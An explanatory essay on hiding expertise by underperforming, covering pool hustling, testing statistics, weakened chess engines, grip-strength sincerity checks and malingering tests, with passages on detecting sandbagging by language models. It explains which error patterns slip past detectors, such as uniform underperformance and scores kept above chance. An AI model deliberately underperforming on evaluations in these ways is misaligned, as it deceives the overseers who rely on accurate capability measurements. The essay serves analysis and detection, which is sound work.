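# Hiding expertise by performing worse: erratic behaviour, deliberate errors and their cost

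## What it takes to hide an ability

Concealing an ability means performing below it so that an observer mistakes an expert for a novice. An expert is someone whose best performance on the task is high, and a novice is someone whose best is low. The observer is the opponent, examiner or statistical test that has to judge between them from the record of behaviour. Pool players call this hustling, and in sport and testing it is often called sandbagging.

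In 1997 George Fels used his *Billiards Digest* column, *Tips & Shafts*, to describe a master at hiding his ability. James Cassas, known in New York poolrooms as Brooklyn Jimmy, played just below national class. He would lose a game to an accomplice, or deliberately lose a few to the evening's victim, then refuse to continue without a handicap, such as the opening shot and the right to win by sinking the seven ball. With that advantage he got 15 or 20 games ahead of the victim, at stakes of 50 cents or a dollar. Then he announced that he was quitting and accused the victim of being a hustler who was losing low-stakes games on purpose to raise the bet later. He offered, as a favour, to play a couple more games at $20, and according to Fels the victim usually thanked him.

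These people had watched Cassas lose and then win game after game, and they still took him for the weaker player. For a while, a weak player who is lucky and a strong player who is holding back can get similar scores. What in the record could have distinguished the two, and what would Cassas have had to give up to keep it out?

Money is one motive among several. *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (2026), *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (2026)

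A paper on people who spoil a potential partner's opinion of them because they prefer a different match describes other examples. In job-simulation experiments by Kowalski and Leary, participants presented themselves unfavourably when looking well adjusted would have earned them an onerous task. Becker and Martin collected reports from 162 respondents about behaviour at work that included performing below one's capabilities, sometimes to avoid a transfer or a promotion.

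### Ability and performance

An observer sees performance and has to infer ability. *Optimal adaptive testing* (Deb and Stewart, 2018) separates the two in a model of a tester who sets a person a series of tasks. The person's ability on a task, $\theta$, is their highest possible probability of success. They also choose an effort level $a$ between 0 and 1, which the tester cannot see, and succeed with probability $a\theta$. Someone with an ability of 0.9 who chooses an effort of 0.7 succeeds 63% of the time. Effort isn't tiring or unpleasant in the model, so anyone who chooses less than full effort does so for strategic reasons. For example, a job candidate might feign ignorance on one question to avoid follow-up questions that would hurt their chances more.

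Varying effort can lower performance below a person's ability but cannot raise it above. An expert with an ability of 0.9 can show any success rate from 0 to 0.9, while a novice with an ability of 0.5 can show any rate from 0 to 0.5, so the expert can match any rate the novice can show. A novice may get lucky on a single task but cannot reliably exceed 0.5. A good record is therefore stronger evidence of skill than a poor record is of a lack of skill.

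Deb and Stewart conclude that because anyone can fail a test deliberately, the tester learns something only if success improves the chance of passing. In Cassas's poolroom, players instead earned a handicap by losing, which a strong player could do as easily as a weak one.

The model makes failure a little too easy by assuming that zero effort guarantees it. This assumption suits a pool shot well enough, and Deb and Stewart note that their results do not depend on it. But on a test with two possible answers per question, a person who knows nothing and guesses will get about half the questions right. Only someone with knowledge can reliably score far below this chance level.

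### Two aims

A person who conceals an ability may want to hide both how good they are and the fact that they are hiding something. An expert can hide their level of skill but still reveal that they are concealing it.

A score far below chance can reveal that someone is hiding an ability without showing how much ability they have. Suppose someone answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 30 right. Guessing produces a score that low about four times in 100,000, so an observer can be fairly sure that the person recognised correct answers and avoided them. They may have recognised 40, got all of those wrong on purpose and guessed the other 60, in which case an honest attempt would have earned about 70. Or they may have recognised all 100 and could have scored 100, but chose to get 70 wrong.

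*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), a study of language models told to underperform, traces this reasoning to clinical neuropsychology, where examiners use such tests on patients who may be exaggerating an impairment. It also points out that most methods for detecting sandbagging in language models try to recover the hidden ability, while fewer try to detect deliberate underperformance from the answers alone. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the other.

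How an expert spreads deliberate errors also affects whether they are detected. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a person-fit statistic to language models, which measures how unusual a pattern of right and wrong answers is for a test-taker of a given ability. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of honest performers, the statistic detected models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed uniformly across the test. Uniform underperformance did lower the estimated ability, but an observer can notice that drop only by comparing the estimate with an honest baseline.

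Cassas pursued both aims. Losing games hid his level. Accusing the victim of being the hustler presumably served the second aim, because it made Cassas look like the one at risk of being cheated.

### Measuring the evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a record should change an observer's belief that someone is an expert. It is the probability that an expert would produce the record divided by the probability that a novice would. If experts who try answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and novices 50% of the time, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the observer initially thinks that one stranger in ten is an expert, a right answer raises the probability that a stranger is an expert from 10% to about 17%, and a wrong answer lowers it from 10% to about 2%.

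Taking logarithms lets the observer add up the evidence from separate answers instead of multiplying ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: the right answer is worth 0.59 nats in favour of "expert" and the wrong one 1.61 nats against. Expected evidence is the average of this quantity over the answers the expert actually gives. For tasks with only right and wrong outcomes, where $p$ is the accuracy the expert shows and $q$ is the novice's accuracy, it equals

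$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. For an expert who tries to answer the question above correctly, it is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats per answer.

The formula assumes that the observer knows how accurate a concealing expert would be. Many observers consider only honest experts, so they always score answers with the ratios 1.8 and 0.2. The table compares the two kinds of observer, with the novice's accuracy fixed at 50%. A negative number means that the average answer is evidence for "novice".

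| Accuracy the expert shows | Nats per answer, observer who knows the concealing expert's accuracy | Nats per answer, observer who expects only honest experts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (full effort) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| 60% | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.51 |
| 30% | 0.08 | −0.95 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −1.61 |

An expert can fool the unsuspecting observer by dropping to 70% correct, even though real novices do much worse than that. Further errors only strengthen the false impression. To fool the informed observer, the expert has to drop to 50% and stop there, because a lower score is again unlike a novice's. An expert who misses every question gives this observer more evidence of expertise than one who does their best.

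An expert who matches the novice's 50% accuracy exactly can't be detected from the score, but which questions they miss may still reveal their expertise.

The asymmetry between good and poor results also depends on how hard the question is. On this fairly easy question, a wrong answer from someone who is trying is stronger evidence than a right one, but the reverse is true of a hard question. If 60% of experts and 5% of novices can answer it, a right answer multiplies the odds that the person is an expert by 12, while a wrong one divides them by only about 2.4.

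Because experts can fail on purpose, there is also a limit, at any task difficulty, to how much a novice-like record can lower the odds that someone is an expert. A long record of success can raise those odds without limit. Suppose the observer believes that one expert in four copies novices perfectly. A novice-like record is then at least a quarter as probable from an expert as from a novice, so however long it grows, it can't cut the odds of "expert" by more than a factor of four.

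One idea, which goes back to work by Reeder, is that competent acts should count for more than incompetent ones when people judge each other, because competent people sometimes fail but incompetent people rarely do something competent. In four studies, *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* found that participants roughly shared this belief. They thought a competent person was more likely to act out of character than an incompetent one. It is less clear whether people use this belief when they judge others. In *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017), 96 students rated eight fictional people on a 100-point scale while reading about ten things each person had done. Ratings rose by 18 points for the mainly competent people and fell by 20 for the mainly incompetent ones, and the difference between the sizes of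 these changes was well within chance.

The null result may be due to the behaviours used, such as remembering the groceries without a list or forgetting warm clothes for a winter holiday, which almost anyone might do. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov argue in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* that people give more weight to behaviour they think is rare, and that they usually think high-ability behaviour is rare. This fits the arithmetic of the hard question. It would also mean that an expert reveals more ability with one brilliant shot than with several ordinary ones.

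### What the observer needs

To use any of this, an observer needs an idea of how novices and experts behave, and enough observations to tell them apart. People seem to be good at part of this task, predicting what else someone knows from a single answer. In the preprint *Who knows what?*, Mercier, Morin and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 848 participants learned that someone had answered one trivia question correctly and then predicted that person's answers to 14 others on the same theme. Their average predictions tracked the true probabilities closely. In a second experiment, with 772 participants, the predictions were about as good when the one known answer was wrong.

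Mercier and colleagues explain this with a model in which the observer starts with an expectation about competence and updates it according to the difficulty of the question. The probability of success is $\Phi((\theta-\beta)/\varepsilon)$, where $\theta$ is now competence on an open-ended scale, $\beta$ is difficulty, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model fitted the participants' judgments much better than two simpler rules did. But it has no term for effort, so a failure always lowers the estimate of competence. That is reasonable for a trivia quiz in which nobody gains by failing. In a poolroom, an observer who reasons this way is the unsuspecting one in the right-hand column of the table, who doesn't consider that an expert might lose on purpose.

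Even an observer with a better picture of how experts behave needs enough answers to identify one. Evidence from independent answers adds up, and odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3 nats. An informed observer would need about eight answers on average to collect that much evidence from an expert showing 90% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the observer would need about 150, which is more games than most people play with a stranger before deciding on a bet.

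A player's past results can reveal an ability that a short period of observation would miss. Ned Polsky, who studied pool hustlers in New York in the 1960s, described this effect in *Ned Polsky Interview April 14 1998*. Poolrooms had begun to run regular tournaments with fair handicaps, and players came to know each other's level. Anyone who wanted to gamble could find an opponent whose skill was known, and had little reason to play a stranger who might be a hustler.

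## Acting erratically

The simplest way for an expert with no public record to do worse is to use what they know on some tasks and act at random on the others. A student could roll a die before each question of a multiple-choice test and, on certain numbers, tick a box without reading the question. The student doesn't need to know how novices think or which questions novices find hard, because chance determines which answers are wrong.

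If $s$ is the expert's true accuracy, $c$ the chance level and $e$ the share of tasks on which they act at random, their expected accuracy is

$$(1-e)s+ec$$

The expert guesses at random on a fraction $e$ of the questions, from $e=0$ (full effort) to $e=1$ (pure guessing). Only deliberate errors can bring the expected score below chance. To reach a target accuracy $t$, the expert needs $e=(s-t)/(s-c)$, where $s$ is their accuracy at full effort and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. An expert who can answer 97% of the questions and wants to score 60% must guess on 51% of them if each has four options. With two options, they must guess on 79%, because half of the guesses would be right.

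### Easy and hard questions

Suppose a four-option test has 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Novices get 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, while the expert can get 99% and 95% right. The table gives the average number of right answers.

| | Novice | Expert at full effort | Expert guessing on 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (20) | 18 | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| Hard questions (20) | 6 | 19 | 11.8 |
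| Total | 24 | 38.8 | 24 |

An observer who sees only the total learns very little. The guessing expert's total varies slightly more from test to test than a novice's, with a standard deviation of 3.1 against 2.4, but that difference provides only about 0.07 nats of evidence per test. The individual answers provide about 9.5 nats to an observer who knows how such an expert behaves, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by about 13,000. With full effort, the answers would have provided 20.7 nats, so giving up 15 of 39 right answers removes only a little over half of the evidence.

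Guessing more or less often would not solve the problem. The expert's accuracy is higher on easy questions than on hard ones by $(1-e)(0.99-0.95)$, which is at most 4 percentage points, while the difference for novices is 60 points. To match the novice on both kinds of question, the expert would have to guess on 12% of the easy ones and 93% of the hard ones, so they would need to know which questions novices find hard.

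An observer who suspects random guessing can estimate the expert's real ability. An expert should get nearly all of the easy questions right, so 61% accuracy on them implies guessing about 52% of the time. If the expert guessed equally often on the hard questions, 59% accuracy there implies that they can answer about 96% of them. This estimate is rough with only 20 questions of each kind, but it improves on a longer test.

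All of this requires questions that vary widely in difficulty. If novices answered 65% of one half of the test correctly and 55% of the other, the same guessing expert would leave only about 0.14 nats of information in the answers.

### Person-fit statistics

In test theory, person-fit statistics measure this kind of mismatch. Tendeiro's *Package 'PerFit'* offers about a dozen of them for tests with right and wrong answers. Some compare a person's answers with those of everyone else who took the test, and others compare them with a statistical model of ability and difficulty.

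The number of Guttman errors is one of the easiest measures to compute. A Guttman error is a pair of questions where someone got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. The 40-question test has 400 pairs of one easy and one hard question. On average, a novice makes about 12 Guttman errors among these pairs, and the guessing expert makes about 92.

Another, the $l_z$ statistic, starts from $l_0$, the logarithm of the probability that an honest person of a given ability would give exactly these answers. It then compares $l_0$ with its mean and standard deviation among honest people of that ability:

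$$l_z=\frac{l_0-\mathrm{E}(l_0)}{\mathrm{SD}(l_0)}$$

An $l_z$ near zero is ordinary, and a strongly negative one means that the pattern is improbable. With the novices' success rates from the example, the guessing expert's $l_z$ averages about −5.2.

An observer needs a model of how honest people answer to compute $l_z$, but no theory of how an expert would cheat. But a low value shows only that the pattern of answers is unusual. A novice who lost concentration during the easy questions, or copied a neighbour's answers to the hard ones, could also produce a low value.

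A single number also doesn't show at which levels of difficulty a person's answers are unusual. Sijtsma and Meijer (2001), in *The Person Response Function as a Tool in Person-Fit Research*, instead consider a curve that gives one person's probability of a right answer at each level of difficulty. In the example, the novice's curve falls from 90% to 30% as difficulty increases, while the guessing expert's is almost flat.

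Real tests are rarely as clear as this example. In *Methodology Review*, Meijer and Sijtsma found sound methods for the Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty. Under other models, most of the statistics depart from their theoretical distributions on short and moderately long tests, so a cutoff meant to flag 5% of honest people may flag more or fewer. The detection rate also depends on the type of misfit.

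*Person Fit Statistics* repeats four options that Smith listed in 1985 for handling a suspicious record: report separate ability estimates for parts of the test, correct the pattern and estimate again, withhold the result and retest, or treat the error as negligible. Separate estimates would work well against random errors, because the guessing expert answers hard questions correctly about twice as often as the novice.

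### Weakened chess programs

The same problem arises in chess, where the best programs beat any human, so people who want an even game play against weakened versions. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, has a setting that works rather like the student's die. According to its option text, the program considers several candidate moves and, with a probability that depends on the skill level, plays a weaker one. Another common method is to limit how many moves ahead the program looks, which the free chess site Lichess did in 2020 to offer eight levels of opponent.

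Both methods make a program lose more games. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether looking less far ahead also makes it play like a weaker person. They took about 500,000 positions from games in each of nine rating ranges between 1100 and 1900, on a site where the average rating was 1525, and checked whether the program chose the move the human had played in each position.

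Versions of Stockfish limited to different depths matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones. The stronger versions best predicted players at almost every level, so limiting Stockfish's depth generally doesn't make it better at predicting weak players.

The experiment did not include random blunders, but the mixing formula gives a rough estimate of their effect. The deepest version matched about 36% of the moves of players rated 1100. In a position with 20 legal moves, a random move would match about 5% of the time. If the program moved at random on one turn in five, its match rate would fall to about 30%. The blunders would make the program easier to beat, but it would play even less like the person it was supposed to resemble.

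McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained nine neural networks, the Maia models, to predict the next human move, each on 12 million games from one rating range. The five models with detailed results reached peak accuracies of 50.8% to 52.9%, and each was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. The Maia models also predicted human blunders better than Leela, a program that had learned by playing against itself, so human mistakes are not purely random.

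A program that always plays the most likely human move can be stronger than the players it imitates. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a model trained on players rated 1100 had a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. A likely reason is that weak players make many different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often a good one.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program trained on 91 million games. Allie can choose among the likely human moves in proportion to their probability. The researchers tested several versions of Allie and a Maia opponent in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The version that best matched its opponents' strength also looked ahead, and did so for longer where a person would think for longer. Its strength differed from theirs by 49 rating points on average, a gap at which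 the stronger side should score about 57% of the points.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest comparison of match rates, based on 884,049 positions from fast games. The paper's own model, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of the human moves. Allie matched 55.9% when it looked ahead and 55.7% when it didn't. Maia-2, which covers all skill levels with one network, matched 52.0%, and the original Maia models matched 51.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with Stockfish's 33% to 41%, which came from a different set of games.

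No program could predict every move a chess player makes, because players with the same rating often choose differently in the same position. Weak players are also harder to predict. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) found that their program's accuracy generally rose with the ratings of both players. Real novices are therefore somewhat erratic, which makes an expert's random errors a little harder to notice. UniMaia, which adapts a strong chess network to follow written instructions, had trouble playing very badly. When the instructions gave a rating far below those in its training games, it partly went back to playing well.

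A chess program can imitate weak players without losing its knowledge of the game. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were correct about 96% of the time, with almost no difference between settings.

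Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a move. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They do not claim that Maia-2 conceals anything deliberately, and they chose positions in which it was sure to play badly at the low setting. But an observer who saw only the blunders would have had little reason to suspect how much the network still represented.

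### Inconsistent judgement

In a quiz or a chess game, an observer can look up the right answer or ask a stronger program. There is no such answer key for film reviews or prison sentences. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that does without one. They argued that experts must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones, and they combined these two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index:

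$$\text{CWS}=\frac{\text{discrimination between cases}}{\text{inconsistency on repeated cases}}$$

Suppose a doctor rates the severity of illnesses from 0 to 100 and unknowingly sees each case several times. Her average ratings for the cases have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Her repeated ratings of the same case have a standard deviation of only 5. If we measure both spreads as variances, her index is 400/25, or 16.

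Now she replaces a share $e$ of her ratings with random numbers between 0 and 100. This multiplies the variance between cases by $(1-e)^2$ and greatly increases the variance within cases. Her index drops from 16 to about 2.3 if one rating in ten is random, and to about 0.2 if half are.

A low index could therefore come from a novice or from an expert like her. A high index does not prove skill either, since someone who consistently applies an irrelevant rule would also score high.

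The ratings themselves may still reveal expertise that the index misses. If the doctor rates one case ten times and answers at random half the time, about five ratings will lie within a few points of each other and the rest will be scattered across the scale. A novice who is unsure about the case has no reason to produce such a cluster. An observer who plots the ratings could notice the cluster and read the doctor's real opinion from its centre.

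The evidence for the index is mixed even among people with no reason to hide their expertise. Weiss and Shanteau reported two studies in which it separated experts from non-experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In their first study, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the index. A poor score may mean that the index missed expertise the person was using freely.

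### Tests of sincere effort

Inconsistency makes a judge look like a novice on the Weiss-Shanteau index, but in strength testing, examiners have taken it as a sign of hidden ability. They ask a patient to squeeze a force gauge as hard as possible several times, often when compensation depends on the result. A patient who tries their hardest should reach roughly the same limit each time. Someone holding back has to aim for an invented level with nothing to guide them, so their results should vary more.

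The usual measure of variation between trials is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the trials divided by their mean. Researchers also use it to check ordinary strength data. In *Can We Use Grip Strength to Predict Other Types of Hand Exertions?*, volunteers made three maximum efforts for each hand motion and had to repeat them if the coefficient exceeded 10%.

The measure is a poor test for feigning. *Detection of Feigned Impairment of the Shoulder Due to External Incentives*, a review of the medical literature, reports that a 15% cutoff caught 55% of insincere efforts and wrongly flagged about 26% of sincere ones. At those rates, if one patient in ten is feigning, only about 19% of flagged patients are feigning. The review covers cutoffs from 2.5% to 22% and concludes that none reliably separates full from reduced effort.

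The coefficient of variation can be misleadingly high for people who really are weak. A variation of 3 kg is 7.5% of a 40 kg grip but 20% of a 15 kg grip. Two people whose hands are equally unsteady in absolute terms can therefore fall on opposite sides of the cutoff because one of them is injured. The assumption that pretenders vary more is also doubtful. In research outside strength testing, they have even varied less than the real players they imitated.

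Other grip tests are designed to make holding back harder. In the five-rung test, the patient squeezes a handle at five widths. With full effort, grip strength normally rises and then falls as the handle widens. Examiners expect a feigner's results to be flatter, much like the guessing expert's results on easy and hard questions. In the rapid exchange test, the patient switches quickly between hands, which leaves less time to control the force. *Comparing Statistics and Machine Learning to Detect Insincere Grip Force Testing* finds that these tests and the coefficient of variation give "only minimal hints" of reduced effort, and that no reliable method exists.

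The best evidence for the assumption comes from variation within a single squeeze. *Hand Grip Force–Time Curve Indicators Evaluated by Dynamometer*, a systematic review, describes findings from people with arm and hand injuries. In sincere trials, force rose quickly and then stayed nearly constant close to its peak. In faked trials, force also rose quickly but often spiked at first, and the coefficient of variation during the plateau distinguished faked trials from sincere ones. Holding a force steady below one's maximum may be harder than reaching a similar peak on each attempt, which would explain why this measure did better than the comparison between trials.

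Examiners can assess leg weakness without relying on variability. When a person lying down lifts one leg, the other normally pushes down involuntarily. *Quantitative Measurement of Hoover's Sign* describes a sensor that measures this involuntary push and the push the same leg makes on request. Healthy volunteers used it first normally and then while feigning mild or severe weakness. The main measure was the largest involuntary force divided by the largest voluntary force. Someone who pushes weakly on request but hard involuntarily will have a high ratio, however steady the weak pushes are.

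## Making errors on purpose

An expert can also work out the right answer and then give a different one. This affects fewer questions than guessing at random. The expert who could answer 97% of a two-option test had to guess on 79% of the questions to score 60%, but could reach the same score by reversing 39% of their answers. They could also choose which answers to get wrong, which guessing leaves to chance. But a deliberate error requires knowledge that a novice doesn't have.

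### Reading wrong answers in reverse

Suppose a person knows the right answer to a share $k$ of the questions on a two-option test and guesses on the rest. Their expected accuracy is $(1+k)/2$ if they answer honestly and $(1-k)/2$ if they give the wrong answer whenever they know the right one. These add up to 1, so an observer can recover the honest accuracy by reversing every answer. For example, someone who knows 60% of the answers would score 80% honestly and 20% by erring on purpose, and reversing the second set of answers would bring the score back to 80%.

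The observer learns less when a question has more options. If someone always avoids the right answer to a four-option question, their choice rules out one option, and the observer has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, makes a more general version of this point in *Worse Than Random*. He argues that anyone who knows enough to call a method worse than random can generally use the same knowledge to do better than random. His example is a person who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 into a lock with 160,000 possible combinations, even though it failed the first time. Random attempts would work better, but we know this only because we know that the combination stays the same, and that knowledge also lets us do better than random by trying each combination once. A reader's comment on a later repost, *[SEQ RERUN] Worse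 Than Random*, applies the idea to two-option questions. The commenter reasons that a system which gets 80% of them wrong must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so anyone who works out how it does this can reverse it.

A bad habit can also produce results worse than random, as it does for the person at the lock, who doesn't know the combination. But when a test places the right answers at random, most bad habits don't push the score below chance. Someone who always picks the left-hand of two options, for example, will get about half the questions right.

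Yudkowsky allows an exception for adversaries, such as codebreakers, because randomness can defeat another person's intelligence. An expert hiding their skill from an observer is in a similar position. If the expert chooses between two options by tossing a coin, the observer can't find the better option by reversing the expert's choice.

The answers of someone who is merely ignorant aren't worth reversing. Yudkowsky's slogan for this, from a December 2007 essay, is *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*. The LessWrong forum's wiki explains that random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time, so one can't find the truth simply by negating the conclusions of faulty reasoning. Scott Alexander's reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, adds that if people would assert a claim whether or not it was true, their support for it deserves little weight.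 An observer persuaded by that support should return to their earlier opinion, but has no reason to go further and believe the opposite. One commenter points out that a pathological liar is different, because the liar's statements contradict the truth.

*I can't believe I'm stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes unreliability from anti-reliability. An ignorant person is unreliable, while an expert who avoids right answers is anti-reliable. People often confuse the two. In five studies reported in *Failing to ignore the ignorant* (Vaz and Mata, 2022), participants tended to think an ignorant person would probably get a two-option question wrong, and tended to choose the opposite answer themselves. Someone with this misconception who wanted to look ignorant would presumably give too many wrong answers.

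### Scores below chance

Clinical examiners look for such errors in people who may be feigning a loss of memory, sight or hearing. The usual method is the forced-choice test, which Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) describe in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*. If someone claims to have forgotten an event, the examiner asks questions about it, each with one right and one wrong answer, and tells them to guess when they don't know. If someone claims to be deaf, the examiner plays a sound on half of the trials and asks after every trial whether there was one.

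A person whose loss is complete can only guess. With $n$ questions and a probability $p$ of guessing each one correctly, the probability of exactly $x$ right answers is

$$P(x)=\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}$$

Someone who guesses every answer on a test of 50 two-option questions gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The chance of getting 18 or fewer right is about 3%, so an examiner who treats such scores as suspicious will suspect about one guesser in 30. If the examiner gives five such tests and looks for a low score on any of them, the chance of suspecting a guesser rises to about 15%.

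The examiner has to add in the probabilities of all the lower scores, because any of them would have looked at least as suspicious. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* (Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum, 2020) proposes a similar test for feigned hearing loss, but its rule uses the probability of each score separately. A score of exactly 20 out of 50 has a probability of about 4%, which is below the rule's 5% limit. But guessers score 20 or fewer about 10% of the time, so the rule would flag twice as many of them as a 5% limit should.

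Fewer questions or more options per question make a below-chance score harder to detect. On ten two-option questions, a guesser gets at most one right only about 1% of the time. On ten four-option questions, a guesser gets every one wrong almost 6% of the time, so even a score of zero would not count as below chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Most people with a real impairment can do better than guess. Someone with a 70% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly has less than one chance in a million of scoring 18 or below. Bigler's 2014 review of tests after brain injury, *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, therefore treats a score significantly below chance as the defining sign of malingering, the clinical term for feigning an illness or disability for gain.

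### Feigners who stay above chance

An expert can easily avoid scoring below chance. Someone who knows all 50 answers has to get 32 of them wrong to score 18. If they aim for 30 right, or any other score between chance and their true level, they will look impaired without coming near the range that guessers rarely reach. A below-chance score therefore reveals only those who make too many deliberate errors.

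According to Orthey and colleagues, below-chance scoring has identified 40% to 60% of people whom researchers told to feign, while about 95% of genuine performers passed. The feigners' accounts help explain these figures. About 40% said they had avoided the right answers, and another 45% to 50% had mixed right and wrong answers to stay near chance. Fewer than 5% had simply answered correctly.

Orthey and colleagues then studied feigners who mixed right and wrong answers. They asked students with normal colour vision to feign red-green blindness. In each of 100 trials, the students saw a red square and a green square and were asked to pick the green one. The researchers compared the 73 students who said they had tried to look random with 10,000 computer-simulated guessers. In the standard version of the test, total scores did not distinguish the two groups.

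The order of the answers was more informative. When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time instead of 50%. A test of 20 questions is too short to show this clearly. It has only 19 opportunities to switch, so the expected number of switches is 11.4 at 60% and 9.5 at 50%, a difference of less than one standard deviation. With 100 questions, the difference is about two standard deviations.

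The researchers measured detection by the probability that a randomly chosen feigner would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser, where 50% means the measure is useless. Counting switches gave 69% in the standard version. If every student had switched 60% of the time, the figure would have been about 92%, so many must have imitated chance better than that.

In another version, the squares varied from almost transparent to solid. This should make no difference to someone who can't tell the colours apart, but a feigner might think that even a colour-blind person would notice the more solid ones. Accuracy changed significantly with solidity for 28% of the students in this version, rising for some and falling for others, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. Counting switches no longer worked reliably, perhaps because the students were thinking about the squares instead of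 the sequence.

No colour-blind people took part, which is a weakness of the comparison. Pure red and pure green also differ in brightness on a screen, so colour-blind people might not have answered entirely at random.

### Cutoffs above chance

To identify feigners who stay above chance, examiners use tasks that look difficult but that people with real impairments can usually do. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a common example, the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM). The examiner shows the person 50 line drawings, then presents each one beside a new drawing and asks which they saw before. After each choice, the examiner tells them whether it was right. The examiner then repeats the procedure, and anyone who scores below 45 on the second round takes a further test later. A score of about 45 or lower on the second round or the later test raises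 suspicion.

This cutoff is far above the 18 needed for a score below chance. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, it flagged 16 of 20 instructed feigners (80% sensitivity) and none of the 20 or so people who weren't feigning (100% specificity). With so few honest participants, that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 14%. A second recognition test flagged 14 of the feigners, and the two together flagged 18.

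A higher cutoff catches more feigners but also wrongly flags more honest people. *Performance validity in outpatients with multiple sclerosis and cognitive complaints* used another forced-choice memory test, the Amsterdam Short-Term Memory Test, which is scored from 0 to 90. The recommended cutoff of 84 or lower has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 90%. The study used 82 or lower instead, which raised the specificity to 95% but reduced the sensitivity to 67%.

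Bigler finds that most people with a brain injury pass such tests. He is less sure how to interpret scores below the cutoff but far above chance, and presents cases in which a rigid cutoff could mislead. Neurological and psychiatric conditions may lower a score, and so may the circumstances of testing. A score of 40 out of 50 is improbable by chance because the person remembered most of the drawings, so its improbability doesn't explain the errors.

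### When the questions get harder

Comparing answers to easy and hard questions can reveal deliberate errors as well as random ones. Orthey and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederick and Foster with 100 puzzles about abstract figures. The easiest were so simple that people with real cognitive impairments could solve them, and the hardest were so difficult that even healthy people had to guess. Honest performance declines gradually as the puzzles get harder. Participants who faked poor performance scored below chance on the easy puzzles and closer to chance on the hard ones.

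The formulas for two-option questions explain this reversal. As questions get harder, the share of answers a person knows falls towards zero. An honest person's accuracy therefore falls from near 100% to 50%. The accuracy of someone who avoids every answer they know rises from near 0% to 50%, because on the hardest questions they no longer know which answer to avoid.

Someone who deliberately gives wrong answers to half of the questions they know scores 50% throughout. Like the guessing expert, they fail easy questions that real patients can answer.

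People who fake poor performance may make more deliberate errors when the questions only seem harder. Orthey and colleagues cite a case from Hiscock and Hiscock in which a patient had to remember a five-digit number and then pick it from two options. The wait was five seconds in the first 24 trials, ten in the next 24 and fifteen in the last 24. A five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after ten and fifteen. Apparently, he expected a genuinely impaired patient to do worse after a longer wait, so he made more deliberate errors.

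Examiners can also compare groups whose injuries differ in severity. *The detection of malingering in whiplash-related injuries* describes a study by Greiffenstein and Baker in which insurance claimants with chronic whiplash and minor head injuries were more likely to do badly on memory tests than people with severe injuries. People with severe injuries would be expected to do worse, so the result suggests that some of the claimants were feigning, but it doesn't identify which ones. Pain or distress may also have affected some claimants' performance.

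### Coaching

Most of these tests work only if the person misunderstands them. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* points out that someone who notices how easy the task is may recognise its purpose, perform normally and make their errors on the other tests in the session instead. In the TOMM comparison above, eight of the 20 instructed feigners later identified the TOMM as a test for malingering, as did three of the people who weren't feigning.

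Outside the laboratory, help is easy to find. The coaching study cites a survey in which 48% of US lawyers thought they should give their clients information about psychological tests. It also reports that lawyers in brain-injury cases regularly do so and that people can read about the tests online.

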